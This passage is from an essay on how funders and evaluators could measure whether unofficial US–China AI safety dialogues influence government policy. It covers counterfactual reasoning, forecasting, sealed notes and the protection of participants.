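Dated drafts can show when a phrase was added. TC260 circulated its requirements for generative AI for comment in October 2023, so an evaluator can check whether that draft already had the line about deception and self-replication or whether it was added over the winter. The 2025 version of the safety framework, as quoted by China Daily, warns about AI that self-replicates and seeks external power. This warning repeats the 2024 version almost word for word, so although it seems to echo the Beijing red lines, it is not evidence that the later dialogues in Venice or Shanghai had any effect.

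Only additions to the text need explaining. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the main additions in the 2025 version are longer discussions of open-source models, jobs and catastrophic risks. Its drafters also put human control at the top of a new list of principles and suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Both changes fit the concerns of the Shanghai signatories, who had met two months earlier, but a joint document by many organizations was probably well advanced by then. Sheehan and Singer trace the changes to a year of technical advances, including the spread of open-source models. Singer convenes US–China dialogues himself, yet their article doesn't attribute any of the changes to dialogues.

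An evaluator should give rare phrases far more weight than common ones. Suppose that "human control" appears in 40% of AI policies that a dialogue didn't influence and 50% of those it did. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so finding the phrase in a policy raises a 25% probability that the dialogue influenced it to only 29%. If an odd phrase appears in 1% of uninfluenced policies and 10% of influenced ones, the ratio is 10, and finding it raises the same probability to 77%. These percentages are made up, but a researcher could estimate how often a phrase appears without influence by counting its occurrence in a few hundred policies from governments that had no contact with the dialogue.

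Explicit credit is better evidence still. In an article on red lines for AI, the World Economic Forum (2025) named IDAIS and its Beijing statement as having explored a similar concept. The Forum is not a government, and it did not say that the idea came from them. But a similar acknowledgement in a single government document would be stronger evidence than dozens of matching phrases.

### When governments adopt the words and nothing else

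Even clear copying would only show that a dialogue had changed what a government says or writes. Chinese AI companies adopted safety commitments that closely resemble those made at the Seoul summit, so a text comparison would count them as a success. But according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has fulfilled them, and companies elsewhere have a patchy record too. DeepSeek did not join when Chinese companies renewed the domestic pledges in 2025.

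China's frameworks are not binding either, but TC260 turns parts of them into standards. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and it has since completed some of the planned standards on labeling AI-generated content. Labeling serves the Party's long-standing interest in controlling information, and no IDAIS statement made it a main proposal. Ten days after releasing the second framework, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks, which is closer to what the scientists wanted.

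Registration would be a stricter test. Scientists at Ditchley and Beijing asked for it, and TC260 recommended it in its 2024 framework for systems above "a certain threshold", without giving a number. If a Chinese regulator sets one, the recommendation will have become a rule. If a developer then files model details it would otherwise have kept private, practice will have changed. An evaluator could then ask the officials who chose the number where they got it.

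## Counterfactual reasoning and forecasts

Suppose a Chinese regulator sets a threshold for registering AI models, and the official who chose the number says he took it from a dialogue statement. The evaluator still doesn't know whether the dialogue mattered, because the regulator might have found a similar number in a scientific paper a month later. Every claim of influence includes a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Anyone who says that a dialogue led to an incident channel implies that without the dialogue there would have been no channel, or a later or weaker one.

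Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers who can't run experiments have only two ways to test a causal claim. They can find real cases that resemble the one in question but lack the supposed cause, or they can imagine the same case without it. Comparable cases of AI dialogues are scarce, so evaluators mostly have to imagine what would have happened without the dialogue, and they often don't say that they are doing this. This makes wishful thinking easy. Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, observes that political leaders defend their policies by claiming that other choices would have led to disaster. A convener can defend a dialogue in the same way.

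### Rules for imagining history without a dialogue

Fearon advises changing as little of history as possible. It is very hard to say what Europe would have been like in 1914 without nationalism, but much easier to say what would have happened if one leader had chosen another option he is known to have considered. For an AI dialogue, supposing that the main donor ran out of money would be a small change, while supposing that Chinese and American experts never spoke to each other would be a large one.

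The imagined change must also be consistent with the facts that the argument relies on. Fearon takes this requirement from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called it "cotenability". For example, an evaluator might claim that Biden and Xi would not have made their statement on nuclear weapons without the Track 2 dialogues. If the evaluator imagines that Beijing had banned its scholars from attending, relations in that world would be much worse, and this alone could have prevented the statement. The evaluator would then credit the dialogues with the effect of better relations.

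Fearon thinks a counterfactual that removes a dialogue should be judged by whether removing it would also have changed something else that affected the outcome. He rejects the objection, sometimes raised by critics, that the imagined change could never have happened. They might argue, for example, that the dialogue had such strong backing that somebody would always have paid for it.

In 1996 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed a set of criteria for judging counterfactuals, one of which is that a counterfactual should have implications that somebody can check. Nobody can observe the imagined world, but the reasoning used to fill it in also applies to the real one. If someone argues that without a dialogue officials would never have thought of sharing incident reports, then governments with no such dialogue should not have thought of it either.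 The G7 countries had included incident sharing in their code of conduct for AI developers by October 2023, so the argument fails.

A factor can pass these tests without being a useful cause. Pascal suggested that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her and history would have gone differently. Fearon doubts that this makes her nose a cause of the First World War, because a nose of that length did not make the war any more likely than countless other outcomes. Similarly, two future negotiators might become friends because they shared a taxi from a dialogue to the airport. Even if an agreement depended on that taxi, a donor could not get more agreements by paying for more taxis.

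### Kissinger, Pugwash and the opening to China

Founders Pledge retells a story from the historian Niall Ferguson about Henry Kissinger, who attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s as a Harvard professor. In 1966 he noticed that Soviet attitudes toward China had soured. His Pugwash contacts got him invited to Prague, where in 1967 he talked to Antonín Šnejdárek, who was involved in both Pugwash and Czech intelligence. Šnejdárek surprised him by saying that the Soviets were worried about a rapprochement between the United States and China. In 1969 Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. Nixon went to Beijing in 1972.

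Founders Pledge funds dialogues and so has reason to favor this story, but it declines to credit Pugwash with the opening to China. Its researcher thinks Kissinger could easily have relied on his knowledge of how European powers once balanced against each other, or that any national security adviser would have seen the opportunity.

The rules for counterfactuals support this judgment. The smallest useful change is that Kissinger catches the flu and misses the trip to Prague. Removing Pugwash altogether would also remove any effect it had on the test ban, and so alter the Soviet–American relations that the counterfactual is meant to hold constant. A missed trip would not have prevented the border fighting, made Moscow less afraid, or changed Nixon's views. In October 1967, before he hired Kissinger, Nixon wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States could not leave China outside the family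 of nations forever.

If Šnejdárek gave Kissinger the idea, it should appear in Kissinger's work after the trip to Prague, and it does. In May 1968 Kissinger helped write a speech for Nelson Rockefeller, Nixon's rival for the Republican nomination, about a triangle of relations between Washington, Beijing and Moscow. But if contacts like these were necessary, politicians without them should have been slower to consider an opening to China, and Nixon was not. The conversation in Prague may have influenced how Kissinger thought about China, but the opening would very probably have happened without it.

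### Creating an outcome, hastening it or changing its content

Even if the opening to China would have happened anyway, the conversation in Prague could have made it happen sooner or changed its content. A national security adviser who already knew that Moscow feared a rapprochement might have moved a few months earlier than one who had to find out. Kissinger might also have put more effort into using China as leverage over the Soviet Union. Founders Pledge's doubts are mainly about whether Pugwash created the opening.

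An evaluator has to specify the period a counterfactual covers, because a change that prevents an event this year may only postpone it. Fearon raises this problem with Alfred Stepan's account of Brazil's 1964 military coup. Stepan, a political scientist, argued that President João Goulart brought the coup on himself, partly by being lenient with mutinous sailors. Fearon points out that if no civilian could have governed Brazil for long under those conditions, Goulart's choices mattered less than Stepan suggested.

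These distinctions greatly affect what a dialogue is worth. Suppose an AI incident channel is worth $10 million a year to the world and will last ten years. A dialogue that creates the channel adds $100 million. One that brings it forward by six months adds only $5 million. One that doesn't change when the channel opens, but gets the two governments to include military systems and so makes the channel 20% more valuable, adds $20 million. A convener could say in all three cases that the dialogue "contributed to the channel".

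### Why substitutes matter

A dialogue's effect depends on what would have happened without it. Officials could have raised the same idea themselves, scientists could have published it, or another dialogue may already have been discussing it.

Suppose that a dialogue has a 30% chance of getting a certain idea to the right official. If there is no other route, the dialogue adds 30 percentage points. Now suppose that official channels have a 50% chance of delivering the same idea, a published paper has 30%, and a second dialogue has 30%. If these chances are independent, the official will hear of the idea without the first dialogue with probability

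$$1 - (0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.7) \approx 0.76$$

Adding the first dialogue raises this to about 0.83, a gain of only seven points, although the dialogue is as good at delivering ideas as before.

The same arithmetic applies to the number of dialogues. If 12 dialogues each have a 30% chance of reaching the official and there is no other route, the chance that at least one of the first 11 succeeds is 98%, and the twelfth adds just over half a percentage point. Founders Pledge lists how many dialogues are enough among the questions it has not answered. As with the participants in a single dialogue, the real chances aren't independent, and an official who isn't listening will ignore all 12.

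Some substitutes for a dialogue are worse than they look. Soviet scientists in 1964 could read American articles against missile defense, but the writers mostly argued from American interests, and readers in Moscow could not ask them questions. Substitutes can also disappear, as the official AI talks did between 2024 and 2026, and a dialogue that looked redundant may then add a lot.

### Recording the counterfactual in advance

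People who know how something turned out find it hard to imagine other outcomes. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes a study in which Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts were overconfident, showed hindsight bias (believing afterward that they had known all along), and tended to reason about counterfactuals in self-serving ways. An evaluator can avoid hindsight bias by asking people, before anyone knows the outcome, what states would do without the dialogue.

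Suppose a dialogue is scheduled for March, and the question is whether the United States and China will agree on thresholds for AI incident alerts by the end of the year. The evaluator asks a group of forecasters for several probabilities. The answers in the table are made up.

| What the forecasters estimate | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|
| Before the meeting, with no conditions | 21% |
| If the meeting takes place | 22% |
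| If the meeting is cancelled for whatever reason | 8% |
| If the meeting is cancelled because the donor runs out of money | 20% |
| After the meeting, given what is known about it | 30% |

The meeting's expected effect is the difference between 22% and 20%, or two percentage points. The other comparisons are tempting but wrong.

Comparing 22% with 8% overstates the meeting's effect sevenfold, because most cancellations would follow a political crisis, which would also make an agreement less likely. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes an observed condition, which happens to be true, from an intervention, where somebody changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Naming a harmless reason for the cancellation in the survey question makes it a question about an intervention, and follows Fearon's advice about small, consistent changes.

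Comparing forecasts from before and after the meeting is also misleading. Good forecasters know that the meeting will probably happen, so their first estimate already includes its likely effect. Over many meetings, good and bad surprises should cancel out. A rise from 21% to 30% shows that this meeting went better than expected. It could also mean that participants discovered an existing willingness to agree, which is useful to know but is not an effect of the meeting on the other government.

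Forecasts for several deadlines can help to separate a meeting's effects on whether an agreement happens, when it happens and what it contains. Suppose the meeting raises the chance of an agreement by two points for the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, but does not change the chance for the end of 2029. The meeting then brings the agreement forward without making it more likely in the end. A two-point higher chance over two years brings it forward by 0.04 years on average, or about two weeks. Forecasters could show effects on content by answering a separate question about whether the agreement will cover military systems.

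Forecasters should probably keep their forecasts sealed until the deadline, because publishing them could change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a government that responds to a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections and so prevents the rise. Similarly, officials who read that outsiders see almost no chance of an agreement might stop trying to reach one.

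### How accurate are forecasts about worlds that never happen?

If the meeting takes place, the evaluator will learn whether there was an agreement and can score the 22% forecast along with many others. Nobody can score the 20% forecast, because the donor did not run out of money. Even a forecaster with an excellent record on real events could be bad at estimating what would have happened if the donor had.

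The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a program to study counterfactual forecasts. Its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that there had been little research on how accurate these forecasts are, although organizations regularly draw lessons from them. Because history can't be rerun to check a forecast, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about simulations instead.

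Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. One simulation used the computer game *Civilization V*, in which empires compete for power, with the computer playing every side. Forecasters read a long report on one game, then predicted how it would have gone under some change, such as the river around the Inca capital drying up at the start. The researchers could replay the game with that change and compare the forecasts with the result.

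Four teams took part, including a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. A team of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered 100 questions over a year and scored 0.6 standard deviations better than the students. Members of the public who followed a structured process, alternating between individual work and group discussion, scored 0.37 standard deviations better. The fourth team did about as well as the students. Epidemiologists who made their own predictions about a simulated pandemic were "way off", according to the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who worked with the superforecasters.

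So people can be skilled at counterfactual forecasting, and a good process probably helps. But these scores only compare the teams with one another, and don't show whether even the best team could detect an effect of two percentage points. The superforecasters also had a big advantage over anyone forecasting diplomacy, because US–China relations can't be rerun, while they could run 50 games of *Civilization V* to see how often things happened before answering questions about it.

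AI models have since taken similar tests. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a larger version of the benchmark, covered 24 models and three simulations, with 1,000 replays from each starting point. In a strategy game, the researchers told the models one true fact about the future and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount, so on average their revised forecasts were no better than their first ones.

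The models did better on interventions in a simulated epidemic, where all 23 that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But epidemics, unlike diplomacy, follow fairly well-known equations. The models also overestimated rare events. In a city simulation, events that happened in an average of 1.5% of replays got average forecasts of 5% to 30%, depending on the model. The researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, so these results probably understate what the models can do.

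Some of these errors matter less than others. If a forecaster's estimates are five points too high both with and without the meeting, the difference between them is still correct. An error in how much the forecaster revises the estimate because of the meeting does not cancel out, and the evaluator of a dialogue wants to know the size of that revision.

### What AI forecasters make affordable

On ordinary questions about real events, AI has nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about 20 points in spring 2025.

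AI forecasts make it possible to ask far more questions. An evaluator who wants the five estimates in the table for ten questions about each of 12 dialogues needs 600 estimates. If ten professionals each spend 20 minutes on every estimate and charge $100 an hour, the total is $200,000, as much as a typical dialogue session. With ten AI runs per estimate, at a guessed $1 per run, the total is $6,000. The evaluator could then repeat the forecasts every week and see whether they changed when the dialogue met or when something else happened.

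An evaluator can also give one copy of an AI model the participants' notes from the meeting and withhold them from an identical copy, whereas a human forecaster can't forget the notes after reading them. The gap between the two copies' forecasts is an estimate of how much the notes add to public information. Conveners would have to agree, and the model would have to run somewhere secure.

The evaluator can also run an easy placebo test by asking the model to suppose that the meeting moves to a different hotel, which should not change the forecast. In one such check on a single model, Lee, Merrill and Karger found that a meaningless condition barely affected its accuracy.

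The near parity covers questions whose outcomes eventually become known, and it may not extend to counterfactuals. AI forecasters are also weakest at judgments that diplomacy depends on heavily. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) found that they fail mainly in judging leaders' incentives and whether leaders will do what they say they will. An evaluator could use AI for most estimates and pay a few professionals to check the ones that matter most.

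### A funder's sum

A funder can turn a forecast into a price. If a session costs $C$ and raises the probability of an agreement by $\Delta p$, the cost per expected agreement is

$$\frac{C}{\Delta p} = \frac{\$200{,}000}{0.02} = \$10 \text{ million}$$

The funder would have to pay for 50 such sessions, on average, to get one additional agreement. The next table shows how the price of an additional agreement depends on the true effect, and the return per dollar if an agreement is again worth $100 million.

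| True rise in the chance of agreement | Cost per expected agreement | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $4 million | $25 |
| 2 points | $10 million | $10 |
| 0.5 points | $40 million | $2.50 |
| 0.2 points | $100 million | $1 |

The session is an excellent investment at two points, but at 0.2 points the funder only breaks even and should probably spend the money on something else.

No single case could show whether a meeting has a larger or smaller effect on the chance of agreement. Suppose that chance is 20% without the meeting, and a funder thinks it equally likely that the meeting raises it to 22% or to 20.2%. If there is an agreement, the likelihood ratio in favor of the larger effect is 22/20.2, or 1.09, and the funder's confidence in it should rise from 50% to 52%. If there is no agreement, that confidence should fall to a little over 49%. A statistical comparison would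 require about 8,000 dialogues in each group to tell effects of this size apart.

A funder can decide while still uncertain about the effect. If the session is equally likely to raise the chance of agreement by 2 percentage points or by 0.2, the average rise is 1.1 points, and the expected cost is about $18 million per agreement. (Averaging the two prices, $10 million and $100 million, would wrongly give $55 million.) If an agreement is worth $100 million, the session is still worth funding. But the funder should also allow for the possibility that the session lowers the chance of agreement, which would reduce the average.

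Some evidence suggests that even two points may be optimistic. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) interviewed 15 experts and read many more, sorted their views into four schools of thought, and estimated how each school's forecasts would change if history had gone differently. If the United States had never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, the estimated chance of China trying to seize Taiwan dropped by only three points. Among those most worried about China, the estimated chance of a Chinese military attack in the next decade fell from 39% to 32% if Taiwan had made greater defense efforts. A convener who claims two points for a three-day meeting would need to explain why it had almost as much effect as avoiding two wars.

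The comparison is rough because Scoblic and colleagues estimated the experts' probabilities themselves, in work they call a pilot. They measured what experts would believe, which may differ from what would have happened. An agreement on incident alerts is also much easier to influence than a decision to go to war.

A better check is to split the effect into steps and estimate each one. Suppose a meeting has a 40% chance of producing a proposal that officials don't already have, officials have a 25% chance of taking it up, and taking it up raises the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points. The meeting then raises the chance of agreement by 2 points. If the figures are 20%, 10% and 10 points, the increase is only 0.2 points, though each figure is at most two and a half times smaller and all six could seem reasonable to a funder. The funder can't observe the final effect, but can find out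 over a few years how often a dialogue's proposals are new to officials and how often officials take them up.

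## How a dialogue running now could be evaluated

Finding out how often officials take up a dialogue's proposals would take a few years and depend on people with good reasons to keep quiet. The evaluator also has to start before the meetings do, because records are more reliable than memory. Most of the people Paffenholz and Hashem interviewed about Yemen and Syria could describe few precise instances of influence. The main exception was a Syrian women's advisory board, whose effects UN Women had documented in detail. UN Women commissioned the study, so it wasn't neutral, but it could describe what had happened.

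### What conveners and funders report

Conveners mostly publish joint statements and signs of official interest, such as FAR.AI's account of Chinese officials welcoming an IDAIS statement. Brookings and participants in the INHR dialogue claim some credit for the two governments' agreements on AI, while Concordia AI attributes the nuclear consensus to the official talks in Geneva.

Founders Pledge publishes the size of its grants and its reasons for making them, but its paper on Track 2 doesn't report how each grant turned out. The paper also leaves open how funders could make multi-year grants conditional on "certain markers of success".

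It is unclear whether anyone independent has evaluated an AI dialogue. A funder may have commissioned a review and kept it private. The results conveners publicize are mostly successes.

### The incident line as the outcome to follow

The AI incident line that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would suit an evaluation that runs from January 2027 to December 2029. A dialogue that begins in 2027 can't claim credit for the idea, but the governments have published almost nothing about how the line will work, so it could still influence the details. The evaluator can follow them at all four levels of state behavior:

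- *Speech:* officials say in public what kind of incident deserves a warning.
- *Commitments:* the two governments agree on terms, such as a deadline for replying.
- *Rules:* each government names an office to run the line and gives it a written procedure.
- *Practice:* one side sends a warning and the other side answers.

Several other things could affect the line. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If the AI line has the same reply deadline as the military one, the drafters probably copied it from there, even if a dialogue recommended it too. Politics could stall the line altogether. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump agreed to the alert system while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails. The Chinese Communist Party will hold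 a congress in 2027 and the United States will have a new president in January 2029, so many of the officials whom participants brief in the first year may be gone by the third.

### Predictions and a lottery for the agenda

Before the first session, the convener and the evaluator write down what they expect to happen, both with the dialogue and if it had no influence. For example, they might predict that a participant will brief the American drafters by June 2027, that the drafters will ask at least one question in return, and that a severity scale from the dialogue will appear in the procedure by the end of 2028. If the dialogue has no influence, the procedure should look like the military one or like governments' existing rules for cyberattacks. The evaluator can collect forecasts at the same time.

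The convener could also let chance decide what the dialogue discusses first. Suppose the governments have not settled ten details of the line:

- which office answers
- whether it works around the clock
- how to rank incidents by severity
- how fast to reply
- whether to cover military systems
- whether to cover stolen models
- whether to cover models that anyone can download
- how often to send test messages
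- which language to use
- whether companies can report directly

The convener draws five of these for the first year and leaves the rest for the second. Most conveners would refuse to choose their guests by lottery, but this lottery costs them little, since they get to discuss everything in the end. (If Trump and Xi settle some of the details in Miami this month, the evaluator should replace them before the draw.)

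Suppose the governments then adopt five of the ten details before the second year's sessions begin, and all five are ones the dialogue discussed. There are 252 ways to choose five items from ten, so the probability of a perfect match by luck is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{1}{252} \approx 0.4\%$$

That would be strong evidence of influence. If only four of the five adopted details came from the dialogue's list, the probability of a match at least that good by luck would be 26 in 252, or about 10%. A smaller effect would be hard to detect. If discussing a detail doubled its chance of adoption from 30% to 60%, the governments would typically adopt three of the discussed details and one or two of the others. If they adopted three and one, luck alone would produce a split at least that favorable to the discussed details about a quarter of the time.

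Participants may also talk informally about next year's topics and mention them to officials, which would make the two lists harder to tell apart and the dialogue look less influential than it was.

### Sealed notes

A note-taker writes two pages on the proposals that came up within a week of each session. The notes give the date, which side raised each proposal, and whether anyone said officials already had it in mind. They leave out names and technical methods.

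The note-taker encrypts the notes and publishes the file's hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file and that comes out completely different if a single character changes. The hash doesn't reveal what the notes say, but if someone decrypts them years later, anyone can recalculate it and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published. An evaluator could then show that participants had discussed a reply deadline before the first official draft contained one, which their memories could not prove.

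A third party should hold the dialogue's files. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) suggests Singapore or Switzerland as meeting places because both have fairly good relations with the United States and China, so either could also host the archive. Each national team should write and encrypt its own notes and keep the key, so that the archive's staff can't read them.

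A promise of secrecy isn't enough to keep records closed. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep them closed until the speakers died. In 2011 the US Justice Department subpoenaed the recordings on behalf of the British authorities, and American courts made the college hand over some of them. An archive that holds only encrypted files has much less to hand over, although a court could still try to compel whoever has the key to decrypt them.

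The teams could agree to open the notes fifteen years after the last session, at the end of 2044. By then most of the officials will have retired, and some will be willing to talk. That wait is still much shorter than the 35 years between the Pugwash conference in India and Evangelista's book. Participants who would still be at risk in 2044 should be able to keep their own side's notes closed for longer.

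### Debriefs with three questions

The evaluator speaks to each participant for a quarter of an hour in the week after a session, and again three months later. The survey can cover beliefs, so these conversations can concentrate on what participants passed on. Paffenholz and Hashem offer a framework for this with three questions:

1. What is being transferred?
2. Who is the target?
3. How is the transfer taking place?

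The framework lists 17 possible answers to "what?", 11 to "whom?" and 36 to "how?". The answers to "how?" fall into three groups: sending written ideas to officials, holding meetings with them, and getting participants into the official process as advisers or members. For each answer, the user notes whether the organizers planned it, whether they achieved it, and at what stage of the talks. The table gives a made-up example for the incident line.

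| Question | Planned in March 2027 | Achieved by June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What? | A four-level scale for the severity of incidents | The scale, without its lowest level |
| To whom? | The drafters in Washington and Beijing | The drafters in Washington |
| How? | A memo and a briefing on each side | A phone call |

The column for plans helps explain failures. Paffenholz and Hashem suspect that some interviewees were vague because nobody had ever worked out how ideas would reach the official talks. If an AI dialogue's organizers leave the column blank, the evaluator knows they had no plan.

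An evaluator would have to adapt the framework. Many of its answers involve an official mediator, such as the UN envoys for Yemen and Syria, but Washington and Beijing have none. The framework also stops when an idea reaches the official talks, so the evaluator should add a question about what the recipient did with it.

Simply counting the achieved items would also be misleading, because a dialogue that emails thirty reports would outscore one that gets a single clause into the procedure. Eight of the 17 things that a dialogue might transfer, including a draft peace agreement, appear only in the academic literature. The interviewees mostly talked about softer things, such as research and policy recommendations.

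### What to ask officials

Officials usually can't say whether a memo influenced a confidential procedure, but they may be able to answer a question that reveals less. An evaluator could show an American official two unlabeled lists, one with the five details that the dialogue discussed in its first year and one with the other five. The official would say only how many details on each list the office is considering, not which ones. If four officials answer "three and one", "four and two", "two and two" and "three and one", the totals are 12 for the discussed list and 6 for the other. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because colleagues in one office are counting the same ideas.

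The answers are much more informative if the evaluator also asks the same question before the first session. If the office was already considering three details from the first list, finding three a year later is no sign of influence. Some officials will still refuse to answer, and the evaluator should report how many did. A former official with a security clearance may get more answers than an academic, because officials know that a former official understands what they can't discuss.

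If anyone could ask the questions in Beijing, it would have to be a Chinese scholar whom both teams trust. The evaluator should plan for getting no answers from the Chinese side.

### Contribution analysis and outcome harvesting

Evaluators of aid and advocacy programs often face a similar problem, with many causes, few cases and no control group. Two methods they use would suit a dialogue.

The Canadian evaluator John Mayne set out contribution analysis in 2001. It has six steps, which would look like this for the incident line:

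1. *Define the question.* Did the dialogue help to decide how the line works?
2. *Set out how it could have helped,* link by link, along with the other possible causes.
3. *Gather the evidence that already exists,* such as official statements and the sealed predictions.
4. *Write a first account of the dialogue's contribution* and ask skeptics to find its weakest point.
5. *Look for more evidence on that point.* If nobody knows whether the drafters read the memo, the evaluator interviews the drafters.
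6. *Revise the account,* and repeat the last steps if it is still weak.

Mayne thought an evaluator could reasonably claim a contribution if the explanation was plausible, the program had done what it planned, evidence supported each step, and the evaluator had accounted for other influences. The last condition will be the hardest to meet for the incident line, because the most important influences are inside two governments. An evaluator using contribution analysis can apply the tests of process tracing to each step. The particular advantage of contribution analysis is that it helps the evaluator decide what to work on next.

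Outcome harvesting, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, starts from changes that have happened and works backward. The evaluator asks participants how the people or organizations they tried to influence have changed their behavior, and writes each change as a short, checkable statement. For example, a statement might read, "In April 2028 the office running the line began sending a test message every month. A participant had proposed this to its director in February." The evaluator then asks people outside the dialogue whether each statement is accurate.

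Outcome harvesting suits dialogues because their effects are often unplanned. But it captures only the changes that participants noticed and want to talk about, so it has the same bias toward success as the conveners' own accounts. Sealed predictions help correct this bias because the evaluator can report the predicted changes that never happened alongside the unexpected ones that did.

### What each method could establish

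The costs in the next table are rough guesses for a dialogue that meets twice a year for three years, with evaluators paid $800 a day. Contact drills, in which participants try to reach each other at short notice, test how useful a dialogue would be in a crisis.

| Method | Link tested | Access needed | Cost | Strongest conclusion possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed predictions, forecasts and agenda lottery | Decision | The convener, and the final procedure or officials' counts | $20,000 | Discussed details did better than luck would explain |
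| Sealed notes | Learning | A note-taker in the room | $20,000 | The dialogue had an idea by a certain date |
| Surveys and debriefs | Learning and reporting home | Participants | $20,000 | Participants learned something and say they passed it on |
| Interviews with officials | Taking note and decision | Officials in both capitals | $50,000 | An official used an idea from the dialogue |
| Comparison of texts | Decision | Published documents | $10,000 | An official text repeats unusual wording |
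| Checks on use of the line | Practice | Officials or public reports | $5,000 | The governments used the line, for whatever reason |
| Contact drills | None (crisis use) | Participants | $5,000 | Participants can reach each other quickly |
| Contribution analysis | All five | All of the evidence above | $20,000 | The dialogue was probably one of the causes |
| Study of the archive in 2044 | All five | The teams' keys and retired officials | $50,000, set aside now | The dialogue was, or wasn't, necessary |

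Without the archive study, the total is $150,000, an eighth of the $1.2 million that six sessions would cost at $200,000 each. A funder who held five sessions instead of six would save enough to cover that total.

A small funder could start with the notes, predictions and debriefs, because they cost $60,000 together and nobody can recreate them later. It could delay interviews with officials for a year or two if necessary.

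### Protecting the people who take part

Chinese participants would take the greatest risk by talking to an evaluator. China's revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase that could include almost anything said at an AI dialogue. To help an American or European donor judge a grant, a scholar might tell a foreign evaluator which ministry he briefed and what its officials replied. He could get into serious trouble for doing so.

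The evaluator shouldn't ask Chinese participants for information that could put them in danger. The Chinese team can keep its own notes, encrypted with its own key, and tell the evaluator only that the notes exist. The evaluator then has to study the dialogue's influence on the Chinese government through public documents and what Chinese officials tell their American counterparts. The evaluator might therefore conclude that the dialogue influenced American drafters but learn almost nothing about Chinese ones. That would be a serious gap, but filling it wouldn't justify putting anyone in danger.

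Americans face smaller risks. Founders Pledge points out that the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorized diplomatic negotiations a crime, so notes describing a private draft agreement could embarrass the people who wrote it. For both sides, an evaluator should follow Guest and colleagues' advice to organizers and keep secret who said what. Identifying interviewees by number instead of name, as Paffenholz and Hashem did, would not hide anyone in a group of twenty who all know one another.

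An evaluation can also harm the dialogue if note-taking makes participants guarded. According to Founders Pledge, Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the official sessions and speak more frankly outside them. The note-taker should therefore stay away from the dinners, even though the most useful conversations may happen there. The debrief can recover some of what was said by asking participants which ideas they heard that week, without asking where or from whom. After each session, participants could answer anonymously whether the evaluation made anyone hold back. If more than two or three people say yes, the next session should have no note-taker.

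### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator hired by a dialogue's funder knows that the funder might not hire them again after a harsh report. People who work on US–China AI talks also tend to know one another. It helps to hire evaluators from another field, such as public health or peace negotiations, who don't expect to work with the conveners again.

Several funders could pay into a common account before the first session. A small panel with members from both countries would choose the evaluator. The evaluator's contract would guarantee the full fee and the right to publish, whatever the result. The evaluator should publish the evaluation plan at the start so that nobody can later drop an awkward measure.

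Funders should be careful about tying a dialogue's later grants to its policy influence, which is one possible answer to Founders Pledge's question about markers of success. If third-year money depends on second-year influence, participants will have a reason to exaggerate it. A funder could more safely require things they have no reason to exaggerate, such as filing notes on time and attending debriefs.

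### Harms that belong in the count

Guest and colleagues warn that scientists at a dialogue may spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, which could speed up development and put dangerous techniques in more hands. Avoiding technical subjects would remove some of the benefit. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests weighing gains in safety against gains in capability. He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, but he notes that testing for a capability can be close to building it. To evaluate a dialogue, two outside specialists could roughly score each technique discussed for safety and for capability, and report the worst case as well as the average.

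**False reassurance.** Founders Pledge helped fund US–China dialogues on nuclear weapons in which, according to Reuters, Chinese delegates said that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Founders Pledge cautions against taking such claims at face value. An evaluator can record each assurance in a checkable form, such as "our three largest companies test every new model for help with pathogens", and check a year later whether it was true. If it was false, the evaluator should ask whether any official had acted on it. Participants who exaggerate their country's capabilities can also do harm, by making the other side race harder.

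Meeting the other side can hurt a participant's career or credibility at home. Guest and colleagues think this could reduce the influence of the people most concerned about safety. The evaluator should contact participants who stop attending and ask why, because a survey of those who return will miss them.

While official talks lapsed between 2024 and 2026, the unofficial dialogues may have been a useful substitute, but they may also have given governments an excuse to do nothing. The evaluator could ask officials from that period whether anyone cited the unofficial meetings as a reason not to resume official ones. With the incident line, the danger is that scientists will send warnings to their friends instead of using the official channel. The evaluator could check for this by counting the warnings sent by each route.

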